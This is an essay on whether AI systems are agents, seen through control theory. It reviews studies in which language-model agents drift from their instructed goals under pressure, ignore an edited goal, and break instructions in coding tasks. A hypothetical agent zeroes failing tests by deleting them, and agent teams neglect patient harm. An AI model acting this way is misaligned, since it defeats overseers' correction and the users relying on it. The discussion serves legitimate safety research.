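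Dung doubts that predicting and comparing outcomes is enough for acting for reasons. He suggests that a system should also have beliefs that combine freely and respond to evidence, and the ability to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He presents these abilities as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. That caution seems wise, since many animals probably can't reflect on their reasons, yet few people would deny that a hunting cat is an agent.

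At the other extreme, Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, regards language models as agents that succeed at tasks without being intelligent. He and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders had earlier proposed three criteria for agency: an agent interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. The learning thermostat arguably meets all three. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, objects that an octopus's tentacles also meet them. van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, wants to call a system an agent only if things can be "up to" it. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that present AI systems have genuine agency, partly because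 they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives.

These writers use "agent" partly for different purposes. Floridi's criteria pick out machines whose effects someone has to manage. No thermostat comes close to meeting criteria based on reasons, which pick out systems that one could persuade or hold responsible.

### A low threshold and several scales

Dung holds that agency has a threshold but also comes in degrees. A system is an agent only if there are states that it seeks out and restores when something disturbs them. A table doesn't qualify, and neither does a pocket calculator, which has no state that it keeps returning to. A simple thermostat arguably qualifies, but only just, because it seeks only one state in one kind of situation.

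Above the threshold, Dung compares systems on five scales: how they pursue goals, how far they act and learn on their own, how directly they affect the world, how far ahead they plan, and whether they act for reasons. One system has more agency than another overall only if it is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. The learning thermostat has more agency than the simple one, because it also learns and plans two hours ahead. A simple thermostat and a chatbot without tools can't be ranked against each other. The chatbot can plan, but it only produces text when prompted, while the thermostat heats a room without being prompted.

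This arrangement fits the cases better than a single dividing line. Learning comes in small steps, and a controller may predict the outcomes of some actions but not others, so any sharp line based on either would be partly arbitrary. However, the low threshold means that calling something an agent implies very little. Someone who knows only that a thermostat is an agent in this sense can expect it to counteract a draught, but not to find another way of warming the room if the heater breaks.

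## Whether language-model agents regulate their goals

A language-model agent's goal is usually a sentence, such as an instruction to fix a program or to run a fund with low emissions, rather than a number like a thermostat's setting. At each step the model writes an action, software carries it out, and the result is added to the text that the model reads before its next action. Many researchers now describe this as a control loop. The description is useful only if such agents detect departures from a goal and reduce them, as controllers do.

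### How the parts of the loop correspond

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the loop as

next context = f(context, action, observation).

The context is all the text available to the model, including its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. The probability that the model takes a given action depends on the context. Wang and colleagues treat the context as the state of the system, the model as the regulator and the tool results as feedback. The instruction then serves as the reference value.

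The comparison with a control system works best for programming. The code is the plant, an edit is an action, and automated tests are the sensor. If an edit makes tests fail, the agent can read the error messages and try a repair.

Control theory fits an agent's context less closely. The state of a heated room is its temperature, which is outside the thermostat. An agent's context is more like a controller's memory, because it records what the agent has read and done, and it can be out of date. If a colleague deletes a file, the plant has changed but the context has not. Wang and colleagues hide this difference by using the same symbol for the context in their general equation and for the code in their programming example.

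Error is also hard to define. A thermostat subtracts the temperature from the reference value, but there is no agreed way to subtract a tool result from an instruction. The number of failing tests is a partial substitute, but an agent could bring it to zero by deleting the tests. Outside observers have a similar problem. Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. Without a measure of error, an engineer can't calculate whether a correction is too strong, as one can for a heater that corrects a fixed fraction of the error at each step.

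The most important difference between a thermostat and a language-model agent is where the reference value is held. A draught can cool a room but can't change the thermostat's setting. An agent's instruction is text in the same context as the emails and web pages it reads, so a disturbance can act on the goal itself. Developers put standing instructions in a marked part of the context, the system prompt, and train models to give it priority, but this learned tendency can fail.

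### Six laws for designing agents

Wang and colleagues argue that engineers have built agents by trial and error and that cybernetics can supply the missing theory. They draw on six of its ideas: feedback, requisite variety, homeostasis, learning about a hidden mechanism by probing it, systems that regulate themselves, and channel capacity.

Much of the resulting advice concerns the harness, the software around a model that feeds it results, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. For example, because an agent may continue with its old plan after a failed test, Wang and colleagues recommend that the harness reject any further edit until the agent has written a diagnosis. They also want harnesses to watch for repetition, such as fruitless clicks on the same button, and report that current agents for programming, computer use and research all lack such monitors. The advice is sensible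 and easy to implement, but the paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that starting from the six laws helps designers build better agents.

Two of the principles go beyond the cybernetics they come from. One concerns variety, Ashby's measure of how many different states a thing can take. Wang and colleagues require that

min(V_O, V_I) ≥ V_W,

where V_O is the variety of the agent's possible outputs, V_I that of its internal states and V_W that of its environment. Ashby's law counts only disturbances that would otherwise lead to different outcomes, whereas this principle counts the whole environment.

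Suppose a computer holds 1,000 files, any of which may be damaged, and an agent has to report whether one particular file is damaged. The environment has 1,000 bits of variety, so the principle requires 1,000 bits of output and 1,000 bits of internal states, although one bit of each is enough. The principle becomes reasonable if V_W counts only the differences that require different actions. Under that version, an agent that can click and type but not drag, one of Wang and colleagues' examples, will fail exactly when a task requires dragging.

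A larger set of tools can also make an agent worse. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case in which success rose from 80% to 100% after developers cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2. Wang and colleagues could rightly reply that a few tools that combine freely may allow more different actions than many rigid ones, but this makes the variety of an agent's outputs very hard to count.

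The other principle is to maintain goals in a fast loop and revise them in a slow one. In the fast loop, the harness puts the original task back into the context every 20 to 50 steps, along with lists of what is done, what remains and what is broken. If the same items stay broken over several checks, the slow loop reconsiders the goal and may reformulate it, divide it into new parts or ask a person.

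Wang and colleagues credit the scheme to Ashby's idea of ultrastability, but the slow loop in Ashby's homeostat changed the machine's settings and not its limits. A slow loop that can change the goal can easily remove any error by choosing a goal the system already meets. A thermostat that can't heat a room to 20 degrees could lower its reference value to 15 and then count as successful. Wang and colleagues describe this danger in agents that drift towards easier tasks when their commands fail, and would require the agent to justify a new goal against the original one. But the justification is unreliable if the model that writes it has already lost track of the original goal, so the safeguard depends on a person or on a copy of the task that the agent can't alter. Wang and colleagues add that most existing agents have only the fast loop.

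### Which part closes the loop

Zhang and colleagues locate the controller in the harness. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next except what the harness includes in the new context. When a command fails, the error message reaches the model only if the harness passes it on. They conclude that the model is open-loop and that the harness closes the loop.

Their evidence is that the same model can get very different scores with different harnesses. The benchmarks in the table consist of programming or command-line tasks.

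| Model | Benchmark | With one harness | With another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% | 46% |

For comparison, six leading models on SWE-bench Pro differed by only 4.9 points when all of them used the same harness. This is good evidence that a score reflects both the model and the harness. It doesn't show that the harness is the controller, because a part can improve a system without controlling it, as a better thermometer does in a heating system.

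Regulation requires both the model and the harness. Without feedback from the harness, the model is open-loop, as is the part of a thermostat that compares temperatures when someone disconnects the thermometer. A harness that delivers every error message still regulates nothing if the model ignores them, and in most agents the model decides what to do about an error.

Zhang and colleagues attribute three properties to the harness alone. Control lag is the number of steps between detecting a fault and getting a correction to the model. This concept carries over well from engineering, where late readings can make a control loop unstable. Stability means that the expected distance from the goal never increases. By that definition, an agent that does nothing is stable, while one that takes an engine apart to repair it may not be. The measure of distance must also be chosen for each task. Context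 drift is a statistical measure of how far the context has moved from its initial content, but an agent's context should change as it makes progress.

They write that no property of the model can prevent context drift if the harness fails to manage it. One could test whether the same is true of an agent's goal by changing the model, keeping the harness fixed, and seeing whether the goal persists.

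### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran such an experiment on goal drift, which they define as an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. Their agents managed the portfolio of an imaginary firm, Apex Capital, in a simulation with quarterly steps. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Profitable stocks and low-emission stocks formed separate groups, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

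The researchers then pressured the agents towards the other goal with news of more successful competitors, emails from unhappy investors and distracting technical questions. Once an agent began to drift, it also received news articles praising its new strategy. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change goals.

The main score compares each run to one without pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each set-up.

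After 30 steps, agents that had a simple instruction to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Agents told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. In the profit condition, the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest, with scores above 0.9. A firmer prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case. (The scores run slightly high, because any run that did better than its comparison run counts as zero. Two runs with differences of +0.1 and −0.1 average 0.05.)

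The firmer prompt was less effective when the agent had to change goals. In a second set of experiments, the agent pursued profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then had to switch to its real goal of low emissions. By then, more than 95% of its portfolio was in stocks that did not serve that goal, and the system prompt told it to sell them. A second score, for drift through inaction, measured how much of these stocks the agent still held after ten more steps, compared with an agent that had pursued low emissions from the start.

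This experiment comes closer to testing control than the first ones did, because the agent starts with a large error and has to remove it. Under pressure alone, it can succeed by repeating what it did before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones, whereas a controller that acts on the state of the portfolio would do both.

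Some agents also seemed to lose their original goal. When the researchers asked each agent at the end what its goal was, GPT-4o mini named something close to the competing goal in most runs that combined the switch with pressure, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. An agent's description of its goal is weak evidence by itself, but here it matched the agent's trades.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether drift occurs because the instruction is far back in the context. They replaced the first phase with a single repeated token, which kept the distance the same, and most drift scores fell sharply. They also replaced the agent's own earlier responses with meaningless strings. Drift grew with the number of such examples, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour. This result is harder to interpret, because an agent that copies gibberish can't use its tools and so gets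 the maximum drift score whatever its goal. Most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

If agents copy their past behaviour, a record of another agent's behaviour should affect them too. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more when it continued one from GPT-4o mini. Most of the individual differences were again not significant.

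### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with newer models, using the same simulation, ten random variations and an even more explicit prompt. The score depends on the current portfolio, so an agent can recover from earlier mistakes. If the whole fund is invested, the score is the share held in the wrong stocks.

Under pressure alone, every newer model showed zero or near-zero drift for 30 steps. In the second test, a model took over for ten steps from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. In a harder version of this test, GPT-4o-mini had first pursued low emissions for 32 steps, then spent ten steps failing to switch properly to profits. In the fourth test, a model pursued profits for 15 steps before the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions.

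| Model | Kept its goal under pressure | Kept it after taking over | Kept it after taking over a failed switch | Adopted an edited goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | No | No | No |
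| Qwen3-235B | Yes | No | No | No |

"No" in the table means the model did not do so consistently. Qwen3-235B and the Gemini model without reasoning moved further in the wrong direction after taking over. The Gemini and Claude models with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but did not fully act on it. After the failed switch, most models put new money into profitable stocks and kept the old holdings.

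The last column reveals the most about the reference value. Turning a thermostat's dial changes what the thermostat does. But when the researchers changed the instruction that was supposed to set the goal for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (without reasoning) and Qwen3-235B, both agents carried on as before. The record of past actions influenced them more than the instruction did.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether drift depends on how strictly a model prioritizes the system prompt. They added a user message that contradicted the system prompt, with no other pressure. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it had drifted badly elsewhere. The Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly followed the user. How closely a model followed the system prompt was therefore a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift.

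Some of the drift may come from misunderstanding. After taking over, GPT-5-mini kept its goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. The takeover test under pressure relied on a single record from GPT-4o-mini, so a different record might have produced different results. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over under pressure.

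These results are a partial answer to Zhang and colleagues. The models ran in the same simulation with the same software, but their scores differed widely, so resistance to goal drift depends on the model as well as the harness. Stronger models have since replaced all those tested, so the scores don't describe current agents.

### Trained values as a second reference

An agent's instruction can compete with the values it was trained to hold, as well as with its record. Arike and colleagues noticed that pressure worked best when a message appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe training on human feedback as a control loop in which people's judgements are the signal and reinforcement learning adjusts the model. The values this slow loop produces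 may then act as a second reference value, alongside the instruction, while the agent works.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested this with programming agents. Each agent had to complete 12 tasks under an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code argued for the opposite value. The researchers ran each condition ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

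In one condition, the instruction told agents working on a payment service to skip a repeated security check to save time. GPT-5 mini complied at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in every run. It did not drift in this way when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its instructions in response to arguments for privacy and arguments against storing passwords in the code. Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed its instructions, but under pressure it drifted away from privacy and told the user that it was exporting data without anonymising it.

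GPT-5 mini had been among the steadiest models in the trading simulation, so steadiness in one setting doesn't guarantee steadiness in another. The word "drift" may also misdescribe what some of these agents did. According to one comment, outside auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law and the practice had to stop at once. A human programmer who read this would have good reason to stop, or at least to ask. The experiment shows that text in the plant can override an instruction, but it doesn't establish how often that should happen.

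Longer simulations produce more erratic failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens per run. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a loop and rarely recovers. These failures have no clear link to the context filling up. The survey also discusses compaction, in which the harness summarizes old context to save space. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent can no longer use that instruction as a reference value.

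According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent may not follow its plan, and a check at the end may find a mistake only after much wasted work. Drift is hard to catch earlier because it builds up from steps that each look plausible. The paper's remedy is a separate agent trained to detect and correct drift during the task. This adds an outer control loop, but a supervisor that reads the same long record might drift too.

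### Prompting as control

In the work on drift, the model is part of a controller that acts on the world. Other researchers treat the model as the plant, or controlled system, and the prompt as the control signal. They ask which outputs a user can get by varying the prompt.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, call an output reachable from a given text if some prompt placed before the text makes the model produce it. They proved a limit for a single self-attention layer, the component through which the tokens in a language model exchange information. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average of contributions from the prompt and from the given text. If the text's contribution points partly away from the desired output, the prompt has to cancel that part. Write d for the size of this unwanted part at some position, k for the number of tokens in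 the prompt and γ for a number that depends on the layer's weights, the given text and the largest permitted input. The desired output is unreachable if

d > kγ.

With d = 3 and γ = 0.5, no prompt of five tokens or fewer can work. A longer prompt may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also covers only one layer, whereas a language model has many, with other components between them.

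For whole models, the researchers used a computer search to find prompts that would control the next token. They tested only Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are small and old by present standards. With prompts of up to ten tokens, they could produce the token that actually came next in a Wikipedia passage at least 97% of the time. The figure was at least 85% for the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, and 46% with Falcon-7b for tokens drawn from the whole range of likelihood. The true figures may be higher, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. Sometimes a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely outputs the most likely.

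Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, studied whole conversations. A model is controllable over a set of outcomes, such as replies of various lengths, if a user can reach all of them from any starting point. To estimate what is reachable from one starting point, they sample many sequences of user messages and record the outcomes. Suppose there are N possible outcomes. The chance that m independent samples all miss an outcome of probability p is (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing at least one outcome that has probability p or more is at most

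N(1 − p)^m.

With ten outcomes and p = 5%, 104 samples bring this below 5%. The theorem requires m ≥ N but assumes nothing about how the model works.

In their experiments, language and image models were "seldom controllable on simple tasks". This is compatible with the high figures of Bhargava and colleagues, who searched for the best prompt for each starting text and needed the model to produce only one token. The sampling theorem covers outcomes that the sampled messages produce reasonably often. It can miss an outcome that requires one strange prompt, which Bhargava and colleagues' computer search was good at finding.

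Reachability is also weak evidence that a model will stay on target. A user who finds the right prompt in advance is using open-loop control, which involves no feedback. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) argues for adding feedback during use. It describes a generative model as four nested processes: information passes between tokens, through the model's layers, from one generated token to the next, and between the model and the world. Each process could have its own controller. The paper argues that training can't replace these controllers, because nobody can list in advance every situation a model will face. Trained models often behave well in new situations, however, so the argument supports adding feedback but doesn't prove that training alone must fail.

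### Where the reference value comes from

Better control helps only if the goal is right. In the emergency-room simulation, for example, an agent that resisted every appeal made on behalf of the sickest patients got a perfect score.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned about machines that pursue the wrong goal faster than people can react. By then, a program that learned to play checkers needed only 10 to 20 hours of practice to beat the person who wrote it. Wiener rejected the assumption that people can always step in because they built the machine. Human action also depends on feedback, so the power to stop a machine is useless to people who don't learn in time that they should stop it. He compared the operator to a patient with healthy muscles who can't stand up because they can no longer sense their body's position.

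Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, its users must first make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they want, and not just something that resembles it.

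The warning is conditional, so one can respond either by getting the purpose right in advance or by slowing the machine down where mistakes are permanent. Wang and colleagues propose the second for agents that type commands into a computer. The harness would sort commands into read-only, reversible and destructive ones, and a person would have to approve every destructive one. If an agent acts every two seconds and its supervisor takes ten minutes to respond, then without this rule the agent takes 300 more actions before the supervisor can stop it.

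Having the owner approve each action would not have prevented the bottle factory's mistake. No single bottle does any harm, so the owner would have approved each one. To catch the mistake, someone has to monitor the total number of bottles and compare it with the factory's purpose.

An agent whose goal people can correct should hold that goal against pressure from emails and old records, but give it up when someone with authority changes it. Menon and colleagues point out that agents that resist drifting from their goals may also resist correction. In their tests, GPT-5.1 resisted drift and accepted correction, though only with two clearly stated goals.

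*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* raises a prior question, which it calls the activation problem. Feedback explains how a system moves towards an active goal, but not why that goal became active instead of another, or why the system should act at all instead of waiting or asking. In the paper's example, a personal assistant receives a critical warning from a system at work, several family messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The work warning should come first. But if the messages reported that a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first, and the assistant might pass the work warning to a colleague.

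A supporter of Powers could answer that a higher control loop sets the goals of the lower ones. But that loop would need a reference value that ranks a child's injury against a failure at work, and feedback doesn't supply one. The paper's solution is a rule that weighs the situation against the assistant's commitments and authority, under a mandate that the user can revoke. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments, and the ranking still comes from the user or the designer.

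In the trading simulation, the agent had to notice when the fund reached its target size and then change goals, which is a small activation problem. The newer models in the study by Menon and colleagues consistently recognised the change, but several then failed to sell the old stocks. These models identified the active goal but did not fully regulate towards it.

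## Whether machines that exchange messages form a larger agent

Language-model agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's output becomes another's instructions. Wiener gave a general account of such arrangements in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he argued that to control another person is to send that person a message. For the control to be effective, the sender must also pay attention to any reply that shows whether the person understood and obeyed. Wiener saw no essential difference between giving an order to a person and giving one to a machine, so he called the theory of control "a chapter in the theory of messages".

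On this view, messages can join several machines into one control system, much as a wire joins a thermometer to a heater. It is less clear whether such a system has a goal of its own or only its members' goals.

### Signalling through the shared system

Two controllers can communicate without a separate channel if one can change something the other measures. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen used this fact to show that a simple control problem becomes hard when two controllers share it.

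The system starts in a random state X₀, which follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. The first controller measures X₀ exactly and adds U₁ to it, which gives X₁. The second controller gets a reading of X₁ with random noise of standard deviation 1, and subtracts U₂. What remains is X₂. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, write the cost that both controllers try to minimise as

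average of (k²U₁² + X₂²).

The first controller has perfect information but is penalized for acting, while the second has poor information but is not penalized. If the second also had the first's measurement, it could remove the whole deviation without penalty.

Researchers usually compare solutions at k = 0.2 and σ = 5. The obvious rules are linear, meaning each controller acts in proportion to its reading. Witsenhausen's rule is nonlinear, and has the first controller move the state to +5 if it starts above zero and to −5 if it starts below.

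Suppose the state starts at 3. The first controller adds 2, for a penalty of 0.04 × 4 = 0.16. The second controller might read 4.2, infer that the state is 5, and subtract 5, leaving no error. If the first controller had done nothing, the same noise would have produced a reading of 2.2, and the second controller's best linear correction would have left an error of about 0.9, for a penalty of 0.78.

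| Rule for the first controller | Cost of its actions | Cost of the remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Move to +5 or −5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Move to one of several slightly sloping steps | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |

The last row is Kron and colleagues' solution, which had the lowest cost known in 2012. Both nonlinear rules work because the first controller's action is also a message. The action leaves only a few likely states, spaced widely enough that the second controller can usually distinguish them despite the noise.

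The advantage persists in more extreme cases. For k = 0.001 and σ = 1,000, *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2020) reports a cost of 0.998 for the best linear rule, 0.404 for Witsenhausen's rule and 0.114 for its own.

Signalling isn't always worthwhile, however. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved that a linear rule is always best if σ is at most one half. By their formula, at σ = 5 a linear rule is best only if k is at least about 1.98, which penalizes each push almost a hundred times as heavily as in the benchmark. Below that boundary, the optimal rule is so irregular that the ratio of the new state to the old one never settles, however far from zero the state starts.

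An observer who studied only the first controller would mistake its goal. When the state starts at 0.1, the controller pushes it to 5, so by Powers's test for what a system controls, it seems to be keeping the state five units from zero. The observer can see that the goal is to reach zero only by considering both controllers. Witsenhausen gave them the same cost function to minimise, so in this case they clearly share that goal.

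### Group goals and members' goals

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that a system of language models, tools and people can have a kind of agency that its members lack. They build on the work of Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as something that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. They say a system has functional agency if it can act towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. All three abilities come in degrees.

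These abilities could belong to different members. Suppose one model edits a program, another runs tests, and a third records which edits caused failures and advises the editor. Together, the three could learn from the editor's mistakes, which the editor couldn't do alone. Miehling and colleagues require only that a system can choose how to pursue a goal, so the goal may come from a user. Their position paper reports no experiments, so it supports the possibility of group agency but doesn't show that any existing team has it.

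The opposing view is that a group has no goals beyond those of its members. If the members' goals and how the members affect one another explain everything the group does, a further goal for the group adds nothing to the explanation.

The simulations in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* are good examples for this view. Each simulated agent tries to keep as much influence as possible over its own future state, and treats the effects of other agents as noise. For a simple channel of this kind, the influence in bits is

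½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power).

With a signal power of 15 and a noise power of 1, an agent has 2 bits of influence. If another agent's movements add 4 units of noise, the first agent's influence falls to 1 bit. The program adjusts each agent's strategy in turn until no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Two agents joined by a tendon ended up cooperating when they were similar in strength, but when one was much stronger, it dominated the other. A flock of 125 agents formed two bands moving in opposite directions. In earlier work on a similar rule, in which each agent tried to keep many different views open to it, the flock stayed together and moved in one direction. No agent had the goal of forming two bands, and nothing suggests that the flock did, so an orderly pattern is poor evidence of a group goal.

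But if the opposing argument relies only on the fact that the parts explain the whole, it would also show that a thermostat has no goal. A thermometer, a switch and some wiring explain everything a thermostat does, yet on the feedback view the thermostat has a goal that none of them has. The argument is much stronger when the members already have goals that account for the group's behaviour.

### Information that members hold only jointly

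Some researchers use information theory to look for group agency. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of language models play a guessing game. In each round, every agent names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see each other's guesses or find out how many agents are playing. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

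Identical agents do badly when their guesses must add up to a target number. If the target is 203 and ten agents all guess the same whole number, their total can be 200 or 210 but never 203. They need to guess differently, for instance with three guessing 21 and seven guessing 20.

They also tend to overcorrect. Suppose the agents could see the size of the error, and each corrected a fraction K of it. Ten agents would together correct 10K, so

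next error = (1 − 10K) × present error,

and the error would shrink only if K were below 0.2. A correction that suits a single agent can make a group of ten unstable, and an agent that doesn't know the size of its group can't tell how much to correct.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with an occupation and personality. In the third, the agents received the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

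The main measure is synergy, which is information that several variables provide together but not separately. Suppose a lamp is lit when two tossed coins match and off when they don't. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict the lamp's state, but knowing both determines it, so the coins have one bit of synergy. Redundancy is the opposite, information that each variable provides on its own.

One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's present error V predicts its next error with how well the members' separate guesses X predict it:

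I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

The result is positive when the whole predicts more than the sum of what its parts predict separately. That sum counts redundant information repeatedly, so if ten identical agents each carry the same bit, the result is 1 − 10 = −9. Redundancy can therefore make the result negative even when there is synergy.

Riedl compared the results with those for shuffled data and found synergy in all three conditions. The combined evidence from all the groups was very strong, but only about 3.5% of groups individually passed a 5% significance test, which is no more than chance would produce.

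The guesses of three agents together carried clear information about the group's next error only when the agents were told to think about others. Even then, the third agent added almost no information to the best pair, so the agents were mostly aligned with one another rather than combined in some more complex way. Personas made the differences between the agents' behaviour more consistent, and the instruction to think about others increased this further.

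These changes did not significantly affect how often groups won. Across groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that members need a common target as well as different roles. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends this kind of analysis to check whether a team is more than the sum of its parts.

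Synergy doesn't show that a group has a goal. The two coins and the lamp have synergy but no goal, and Riedl himself warns that very simple systems can have synergy. The test can also miss successful control, as the measure of a thermostat's influence can, because an error held at exactly zero leaves nothing to predict.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team may fail to pursue a goal that all its members know. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a programming task among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

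In the main task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and every missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. The agents could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would already cost an average of $1,080 per patient. The researchers could therefore see which goal the agents gave up. They ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

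With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. One therefore can't predict a team's behavior from its model's capability.

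Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the assembled program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Single agents led by an average of 24 points, but only 4 points remained after the researchers accounted for these behaviours, which explained 84% of the gap.

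That figure may be somewhat too high. The model that labelled the transcripts was told how well each program had performed, which could have influenced it, though it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The experiments with different team designs are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the designs themselves. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and a group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The specification alone did not make agents test more, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of the program.

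In control-theory terms, the original teams had a reference value, but often no member compared the finished program with it. The safety lead makes that comparison and acts on the error. The team is safer as a result, but this is weak evidence for a group-level goal because one member now does the correcting.

### Agents that serve different people

Members may also have different goals from the start. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each acted for a different user but shared a resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers waiting to merge code before a deadline, patients booking at a full clinic, and friends placing a group order or booking. They compared these teams with a single coordinating agent that served all the users.

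The table gives results for three settings. The clinic results are the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient. Results for the other two settings are percentages of the best possible outcome.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
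| Merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

Teams that couldn't exchange messages did even worse with the computing budget, reaching 7% and 2%. Agents in larger teams also left more to others. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

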